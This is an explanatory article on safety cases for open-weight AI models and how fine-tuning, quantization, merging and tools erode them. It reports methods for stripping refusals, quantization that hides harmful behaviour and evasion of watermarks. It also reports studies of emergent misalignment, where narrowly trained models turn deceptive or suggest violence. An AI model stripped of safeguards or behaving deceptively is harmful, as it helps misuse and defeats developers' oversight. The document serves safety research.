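# Safety arguments for open-weight AI models that others can modify

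## Open weights, derivatives and safety cases

Safety arguments for open-weight AI models are the reasons developers give for judging it acceptable to publish a model that other people can download, run and change. The model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, each of which sets how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

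An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls. The host can monitor users' requests and the model's answers, and can cut off access.

People often call open-weight models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data and code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that the weights still matter so much for governance because anyone who has them can repurpose the model, even though nobody can rebuild it from scratch without the data and code. Licence terms are weak protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

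### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that hosts a model usually surrounds it with other software, which may screen requests before they reach the model and check answers before they reach the user. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave that software out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this step trivial. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. That training changes the weights themselves, so a downloaded copy still refuses, but further training can remove the refusals, often cheaply.

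A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, notice a run of suspicious requests and close the account. Once people download the weights, the developer can also no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

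A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but no one can undo the release if the model turns out to have a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. That August it published gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better one, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again.

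The safety training of closed models can also be compromised. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that open and closed models still differ, because the provider of a fine-tuning service can detect the attack and withdraw access, while a developer whose weights are public can do neither. That seems right, although it helps only if the provider monitors for such attacks.

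People value open weights for the same freedom that removes these controls. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself and attack it with the same tools a real adversary would have. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient data there, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. New firms can build on existing weights without paying for training, which makes the market less dependent on a few large laboratories. Security teams can adapt a model to find flaws in their own systems without depending on an outside provider. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such models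 "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Bengio and colleagues judge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

### Derivatives and how people make them

The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released a model. A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing another model's weights, combining the weights of several models, or training on another model's outputs. Most of what follows concerns four methods of making derivatives.

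Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt it to a task, a language or a style of answering. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Lighter methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, so one person with one machine can do it.

*OpenMarkX* (2025) describes quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically eight or four, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Quantizing a model with 100 billion weights from sixteen bits to four shrinks it from about 200 gigabytes to about 50, but loses some precision.

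Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one new model, for instance by averaging them. It requires no new training, and the new model may mix abilities from models whose developers had no contact with each other.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) notes that the student imitates the teacher's behaviour without containing its weights and can have a quite different internal structure. Because the student learns from outputs, closed models can have derivatives too.

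People chain these steps. One person fine-tunes a model, a second merges the result with another model, and a third quantizes it to run on laptops and uploads it under a new name. This matters for safety because a user who wants a model without refusals doesn't need to know how to make one. Tse and colleagues observe that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

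### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by showing that a design followed the rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to think through how their own systems could fail, and the safety case grew out of that objection. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out the idea for advanced AI and put the burden of proof on the developer, arguing that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

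One common way to write a safety case is to set out claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about cyberattacks. The developer first claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer narrows it to the claim that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice security specialist at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then argues that if the model gives a non-expert too little help to reach that level in practice exercises, where the player must break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden string, it will also give too little help in real attacks. The evidence is a set of scores on these exercises that fall below the apprentice's.

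Much of the reason for writing the argument down is to make its weak points easy to see. It depends on the exercises resembling real attacks and on the testers having tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues call such possible failures "defeaters". In one of their examples, a hostile state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get results the testers never saw.

Critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

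Many AI developers already have capability thresholds that a safety case can build on. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A safety case based on a threshold must show that the model falls below it and explain why models below it are safe enough. The threshold may have to be lower for open weights. Tse and colleagues reason that a host can tolerate a more capable model because its filters and account checks reduce some of the danger, and a published model lacks these protections.

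### Unable to do harm, or prevented from doing it

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into several kinds, two of which matter most here. The inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nothing restraining it. The control argument is that the measures around the model would prevent it from causing one. Under the paper's demanding standard for inability, the model must fail the test tasks even after testers have fine-tuned it to succeed, and must keep failing as people modify it during the period of use. An inability argument that met this standard would still hold after the weights were published, but a control argument that relies on the host's own measures would not.

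A trustworthiness argument is the claim that a model capable of causing harm will reliably avoid doing so. This claim is weak for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to behave differently.

How much a closed-model case depends on control becomes plain in Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer already knows that its model, without safeguards, would give real help to an amateur attempting large-scale harm, so inability is out of the question. The developer trains the model to refuse, checks identities, screens requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of successful evasions and updates the defences every 24 hours. It then estimates what all this achieves. Yearly risk in a given scenario is

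R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D the expected damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after spending time t. The risk the model adds is R with the safeguarded model available, minus R with no model at all.

This calculation treats safeguards as adding to the time an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker needs answers to r requests and could get Q answers a day without safeguards. Getting them all would then take r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading refusals, filters and bans. If E(r) is large, most amateurs give up before making any real progress.

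When the weights are on the attacker's own computer, the developer cannot close the attacker's account or require a filter to run. E(r) then shrinks to the time it takes to remove the refusals once, or to find a copy from which somebody else has removed them, and it no longer grows with the number of requests. As E(r) approaches zero, the safeguarded model becomes as dangerous as the model without safeguards, which this developer had already judged too dangerous.

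The rest of the case also fails once the weights are published. One of its main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place, based partly on a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the means to remove them, but publishing the weights gives outsiders the means. The case also requires the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works. A month was quick enough in one simulation with made-up but plausible settings, where risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal method of evading the safeguards appeared. But the developer can't restrict access to weights it has already published.

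Even the cyber template, an inability argument, partly relies on the developer keeping control of the model. Developers can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined, so Goemans and colleagues have the developer watch for them after deployment and take the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that this cannot work for an openly released model, which others can copy and pass on.

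### One model tested, many models released

The central problem for every argument about open weights is that the evidence concerns only one model, but releasing the weights exposes the world to everything that anyone can make from it.

The developer of a closed model has to show, roughly, that model A, offered in setting S, keeps risk below a limit T. For an open-weight model, the claim has to cover every model that people could realistically make from A, in whatever setting they run it. Most of those models will be harmless, such as a quantized copy on a student's laptop or a version tuned for drafting contracts. But the claim fails if even one derivative is dangerous enough and reaches people who would misuse it.

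Engineers can calculate some properties of a conventional machine from its design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that evidence about a modern AI system's behaviour has to come from trials, because these systems are too opaque for anyone to prove how they will behave analytically. A trial provides evidence about the weights tested, and its result may or may not hold after someone changes them. Toh and Jain stress that no mechanism ensures that anyone checks a derivative before people use it.

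One response is to argue that no derivative made within a stated budget would reach a capability threshold (a ceiling claim). To support this claim, the developer must attack its own model as a capable adversary would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that assessments of open-weight models must consider malicious fine-tuning, and adds that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

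A developer can also write limits into the safety case. Buhl and colleagues want every safety case to specify whether the developer will release the weights, which later changes to the model the argument covers, and how long it holds. Their sketch of a case for a closed model allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus a certain amount of extra training. If improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new case. This works if the company does the extra training itself or can at least see it. But the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that someone has exceeded the margin, and a new safety case would not recall the released weights. People can keep fine-tuning a model released today for as long as copies exist, with data, methods and hardware that its original testers did not have.

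## What modification does to a model's safety properties

Modifying a model can weaken a safety argument in two ways. It can remove a safeguard, so that the model gives help it could already give but used to refuse, or it can add capability, so that the model gives help it previously could not. Removing a safeguard invalidates the claim that the model refuses harmful requests. The argument that the model is unable to help with harmful tasks still holds, as long as the developer measured the model's ability with refusals removed. Added capability invalidates that argument even if the model refuses as often as before.

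How often a model refuses can change separately from what it knows, because training a model to refuse seems to leave its knowledge in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examines 26 models' knowledge of different cultures. One of them, OLMo-32B, refused more questions after each stage of its training, yet the answers it did give became more accurate. Questions about culture are very different from questions about weapons, but experiments with harmful requests are consistent with this result.

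### Deliberate removal of refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid an OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst rating on 1.8% of the instructions before the training and on 88.8% after ten examples. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

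The same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, reported a similar result for eight open-weight models from five organisations. Training on 100 examples for an hour on one graphics processor was enough. On 200 test questions from categories left out of that training, the original models answered between 0% and 25.5%, and the modified ones answered at least 98%. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make one of these models, Llama-2-13B-Chat, safe. After modification, that model's average over six general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. The training examples were all in English, but the modified model also complied in Chinese and French.

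Neither experiment tested whether the harmful answers would have worked, so both show that safeguards were lost but provide little evidence about danger. A newer measurement more clearly separates the loss of safeguards from changes in ability. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, removed a single refusal-related component from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20% to 64%, while the model's score fell only from 80% to 79% on school mathematics and from 74% to 73% on a broad knowledge test.

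A developer who relies on a capability threshold will underestimate a model's capabilities if they test only the version that refuses, because a refused question scores no marks. Once someone removes the refusals, the score can rise even though the model has gained no new capabilities. Malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, aims to avoid this underestimate.

Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, including its refusals, and that the realistic aim is to make this training too burdensome for most attackers.

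### Accidental loss through ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to weaken its refusals, but may do so anyway. Qi and colleagues also trained their two models on Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of answers given the worst safety rating from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly did somewhat less damage. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8%, but using a thousand lowered it no further.

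One explanation is that a model's safety training depends on a small part of its weights, and training on a broad new task overwrites that part. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and repairing this damage, gives this explanation but also cites evidence that safety and capability are not so neatly separated. Filtering the training data is of limited use here because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, filters are designed to detect harmful content, and these examples contain none.

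Fine-tuning on some harmless data weakens a model's safety far more than fine-tuning on other harmless data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had filtered the recordings by a measure of proximity, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would see.

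*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared third-party derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the official chat versions. The comparison used 12,538 prompts from 15 test sets. The eight Llama derivatives did 4.9 percentage points worse on average at resisting harmful requests. The four Qwen derivatives did 0.7 points better, but they wrongly refused harmless requests about 20 points more often.

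Han and Takahashi counted Meta's own base model, which had no instruction training, among the eight Llama derivatives. Without it, the average safety loss is about 3.1 points. They also chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the sample doesn't represent what people usually upload. Still, the models' labels were a poor guide to how much safety they lost. A Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety, less than one trained to write code.

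### Training that adds skills

Han and Takahashi's sample included several models that people had trained for new tasks, some of which became safer and others less safe. Sushi-Coder, a coding model built on Qwen, became 13.5 points worse at resisting harmful requests and 15.8 points worse at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. A Qwen derivative trained to call software functions became 18.5 points better at resisting harmful requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones. CyberXP_Agent, a cybersecurity model built on Llama, resisted misuse for cyberattacks better than the official version.

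None of these scores shows whether a model became more capable of causing harm. The cyber score measures whether the model complies with misuse, and a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be very good at planning one. All twelve derivatives did worse than the official versions on general knowledge and reasoning. To detect a dangerous gain, testers would have to measure dangerous skills before and after training meant to teach them.

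People train open-weight models for harmful uses. Casper and colleagues report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found text models tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

Added training is also the main threat to the claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A developer can support that claim by filtering dangerous material out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues find that filtering is more durable than refusal training when the filter covers a whole scientific field. But someone who has the filtered-out material can train the model on it, so this claim, too, can hold only within a stated budget.

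### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared in their control experiment, which presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to learn something about the intent behind the examples as well as the code itself.

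How often this happens depends heavily on the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained separate versions of 12 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and on secure code. They asked each version to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one that began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. In the completion from the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship. In the one from the version trained on insecure code, the speaker went after the person with a gun.

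Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned in both of the researchers' training runs, and three more did in one run. When the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. Part of that result is unsurprising because the test included questions about people's safety. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

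Schreiber and Goldstein argue that people who fine-tune models can usually avoid misalignment by stopping training early. The models tended to learn the coding task before they became misaligned, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. This advice is useful to a careful company, but it adds little to the upstream developer's safety case because the developer can't make anyone follow it.

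Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked at which behaviours change. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which gave 104 derivatives, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test items on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

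where r is the share of bad answers before training and r′ the share after. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad. If a model deceived in 60% of test cases before training and 77% afterwards, Δ would be 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43.

The average over all behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Deception rose most consistently, and even Gemma-4-31B, which otherwise hardly changed, scored 0.425 on it. Answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least, by an average of at most 0.176 for any model. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the content of the answers caused the change.

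Qwen3.8-27B's seemingly good result may be due to the method. Domingues and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning that left much of this model's unusual architecture untouched, and training all the weights might give a different result. They also ran each combination only once.

A short test can miss these changes in a model's safety. The standard test for emergent misalignment has eight questions, and the models trained on insecure code scored zero for misalignment on it, even though they had become measurably more discriminatory on a larger test.

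Some evidence suggests that the tendency toward broad misbehaviour is already present in the released model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a pattern of internal activity that underlies this misbehaviour and exists before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. If this holds up, a model could pass every honesty test at release and still need only a small change to fail them.

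Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the phenomenon but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of that rapid recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. They also found that internal signs other researchers had linked to misalignment didn't reliably track behaviour. It is therefore hard to predict which derivatives will become misaligned, and hard for a developer to justify promising that none will.

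### Quantization

People who quantize a model usually check that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check also detects a loss of safety, using 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved, but the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a four-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

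Compression methods that use the same number of bits can affect refusals differently. Seven of the nine cases came from two four-bit methods called AWQ and GPTQ. In another common format, GGUF, versions with four or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than three points. Other work also finds no steady decline in safety as the number of bits falls. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression can also strengthen refusals, and moderate four-bit versions sometimes do better on tests of trustworthiness. Kadadekar's models had at most about seven billion weights, so the large models that matter most for catastrophic risk may behave differently.

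A model's average refusal rate can also hide changes in which prompts it refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines compressing a model's working memory during a conversation without changing its weights. At four bits, DeepSeek-7B refused 49.7% of 320 harmful prompts, slightly fewer than the 51.9% it refused at full precision. But it complied with 13.3% of the prompts it had previously refused, and refused some it had answered before. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate held steady down to three bits, then fell from about 72% to 13% at two.

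Quantizing a model can make it less safe even when the person doing it means no harm. An attacker can also exploit this deliberately. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that a model can behave well at full precision and harmfully once quantized, so testing the uploaded file would not reveal the problem. Quantization doesn't give a model new knowledge, though, so an inability argument should still hold.

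### Merging

The simplest kind of merge adds a specialist's changes to a base model:

merged weights = base + λ × (specialist − base)

where λ sets how strongly the specialist counts. Ma and colleagues made 120 merged models this way and with related methods. They started from three chat models and added either a mathematics skill or a version with its refusals removed.

The result depended on the starting model. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20% and 17% of 400 harmful requests. Adding the mathematics skill didn't increase their compliance, but adding the version without refusals raised it to as much as 61% and 54%. Mistral-7B, which already complied with 48%, became more compliant with either addition. The merging method made almost no difference.

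However, fixed lists of harmful requests made the merged models look safer than they were. The Qwen and Llama models merged with the mathematics skill looked equally safe on the list. Attacks that reworded each request in several known ways to get past refusals succeeded 66% to 76% of the time against the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% against the Llama merges. Much of that weakness came from Qwen itself, which was also easy to attack before the merge. Someone who merges models inherits such faults, perhaps without knowing it.

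Merging two models that were both trained for safety can erase a safety skill that one of them had. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful prompts and another to grade how harmful a medical prompt was on a four-step scale. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but their grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, which is worse than guessing. The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training had, and largely overrode it. The study covered only one small model and one pair of skills, but it shows that a high refusal rate can hide the loss of another safety skill.

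*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues, more reassuringly, that merging a chat model with the base model it came from adds no new risk, because the base model is already public. In tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, such merges lost some of their protection against toxic language, but their scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed. The argument holds only if the developer published the base model, and it doesn't cover merges with a third model that contains knowledge the first two lack.

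Merging can also restore safety that a model lost in fine-tuning. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods for doing this.

### Attaching tools

A user can connect a model to a search engine, a code interpreter or a program that lets it take many steps on its own. The weights stay the same, so the developer's measurements of them are still true, but those measurements may not reflect what the model can do with the added tools. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may be able to look it up, and a model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry out parts of it.

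Tse and colleagues make the general point that a model's risk can change greatly with its surroundings even when its capabilities stay the same. There is much less evidence on this than on fine-tuning. To fill the gap, testers would need to run the same weights through the same safety tests with and without tools. Until a developer has done that, a score from a chat window is weak evidence of what an agent built on the model can do.

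### Which claims survive

The table shows whether four claims a developer might make about the original model still hold after each modification. "Holds" means the modification gives no particular reason to doubt the claim. Most entries about knowledge are inferred from what each modification puts into the model, because few of these experiments measured dangerous knowledge directly.

| Modification | It refuses harmful requests | It lacks dangerous knowledge | It behaves honestly | It scores below a capability threshold |
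|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate removal of refusals | Fails | Holds | Unclear | Holds only if the developer tested without refusals |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | May fail | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds only if the developer tested without refusals |
| Training that adds skills | May fail | Fails if the training supplies the knowledge | May fail, depending on the data | May fail |
| Quantization | Depends on the method and the number of bits | Holds | Unclear | Holds only if the developer tested without refusals |
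| Merging | Depends on the models merged | Fails if another model supplies the knowledge | Unclear | May fail |
| Attaching tools | Unclear | Holds for the weights, but tools may supply the knowledge | Unclear | May fail |

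## How many derivatives exist and what their original developer can observe

A developer who wants to know what people have made from its model would usually start with Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. Each upload is a repository, which normally holds a set of weights, a description called a model card, and tags that may name the parent model. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories on 28 February 2026. In October 2022 there were 74,970, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024). More than 730,000 of those counted in 2026 were less than six months old, an average of about 4,000 new repositories a day.

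### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the parent tags to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 direct children of IBM's model, 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned versions. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tuned versions.

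The longest chains of derivatives in the data run to nearly 40 generations, but most are short. About 191,000 models were declared as fine-tunes of another model. For roughly a fifth of these, the parent was also a declared fine-tune, and for about 6%, the grandparent was too.

These figures are minimums because the trees include only parents that uploaders chose to declare. If someone fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result without a parent tag, it looks like an original model.

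Model cards could fill some of the gaps, but Laufer and colleagues found one for only 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated.

Some derivatives also drop the original model's licence terms. About 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs had different licences, and the child's was usually looser. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When derivatives of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often one of two standard software licences with no such conditions.

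Information about training data is even scarcer. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. Without the training data, an outsider can't easily tell whether training gave a derivative dangerous knowledge that its parent lacked.

### Downloads

Most of these models have few users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. More than half of the 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, while 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads. Likes are even rarer. Among the roughly 967,000 larger models in Wu and colleagues' data that had been online for at least six months, only 7% had two or more likes.

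Popular models also tend to be better documented. In 2022, fewer than half of repositories had a model card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A developer could therefore learn much about what most people use by studying a few thousand models. This would help less with catastrophic misuse, which a single determined user of an obscure model may be able to cause.

Download counts are only a rough measure of use. Longpre and colleagues point out that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, which inflates the counts. Counts can also understate use, because one download can supply an entire company or be passed around privately. Repackaging splits a model's downloads across different pages. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and the original developer's page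 doesn't count any of these.

### Models advertised as stripped of safeguards

In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper of MIT estimated that people had deliberately stripped the safeguards from about 7,000 models. He got this figure by searching Hugging Face for two common labels.

The newest large count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is higher, at 12,360 repositories associated with removing safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This gave 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into categories. No human checked a sample of the results, so the error rate is unknown.

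Most of the 12,360 (8,164) are compressed copies of stripped models. The rest are 3,471 original stripped models, 547 merges and 178 datasets. After an automated tool appeared in November 2025, production of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Other counts use different definitions, so they can't be lined up to show growth:

- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 models in data from July 2025. They started from a small labelled set and used declared links between models and datasets to classify the rest. Their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any, such as Mistral's first 7B base model.
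- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories by keyword. The keywords included "roleplay", which people also use for models that still refuse harmful requests.
- WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, counted over 6,000 models under a single label, compared with about 600 in 2024. This is better evidence of growth because both figures concern the same label.

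The labels are broadly accurate on average. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and found that they complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. But these searches will all miss most models that lost their refusals by accident, because their makers had no reason to advertise it.

Most stripped repositories are based on models from a few developers. Based on 10a Labs' percentages, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of these repositories. Stripped versions of a new model appear quickly. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss appeared after OpenAI published it.

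One account in 10a Labs' data published 936 compressed copies before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

### Testing public derivatives

Anyone, including the upstream developer, can download and test a public derivative, but testing all of them is impractical. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, and Hugging Face already had 700,000 language models in June 2024. Installing them one after another on a single machine would take more than 13 years, not counting the time needed to test them.

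A developer can test a random sample instead, but a clean sample provides limited reassurance. If a share p of derivatives is dangerous, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all safe is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if a developer tests 300 derivatives and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below about 1%. Among 12,000 stripped models, up to about 120 could still be dangerous, and a ceiling claim fails if even one is. The calculation also assumes that the tests never miss a dangerous model and that the developer can sample from a complete list. Missing parent tags make such a list hard to compile.

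### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a feature that lets a developer recognise its own model under another name. The developer can compare the two models' weights, since fine-tuning often leaves them close to the parent's. It can also train its model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a suspect model. The second method works even when the suspect model is available only through a chat window.

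Fingerprints could identify some of the original models that uploaders don't name, although Casper lists working out which model came from which as an open problem. A developer can train a model to give a specific reply to a chosen prompt, but further training may erase that reply. Comparing weights fails for a distilled model, which contains none of the weights of the model whose outputs it was trained on. Neither method works on a private copy, because the developer can't access its weights or send it the prompt.

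A watermark is a hidden pattern in what the model writes. In one design, the software that chooses each word slightly favours a secret half of the vocabulary. An ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √T/2. In a 400-word text, that means about 200 favoured words, give or take 10. A count of 260 would be six standard deviations above that average, so the model almost certainly wrote the text.

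Unlike fingerprints, watermarks can reveal a private copy if someone publishes its output. But a person who runs the weights at home can leave out the software that adds the watermark. Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove or evade it by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it generates text.

Even a watermark that survives identifies the model, not the person using it, because everyone downloaded the same weights. Casper mentions watermarking individual copies, which would mean giving each recipient slightly different weights and could show whose copy leaked. But the developer would have to control who downloads the model, and once a recipient posts a copy publicly, everyone who takes it has the same mark.

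### Misuse elsewhere and incident reports

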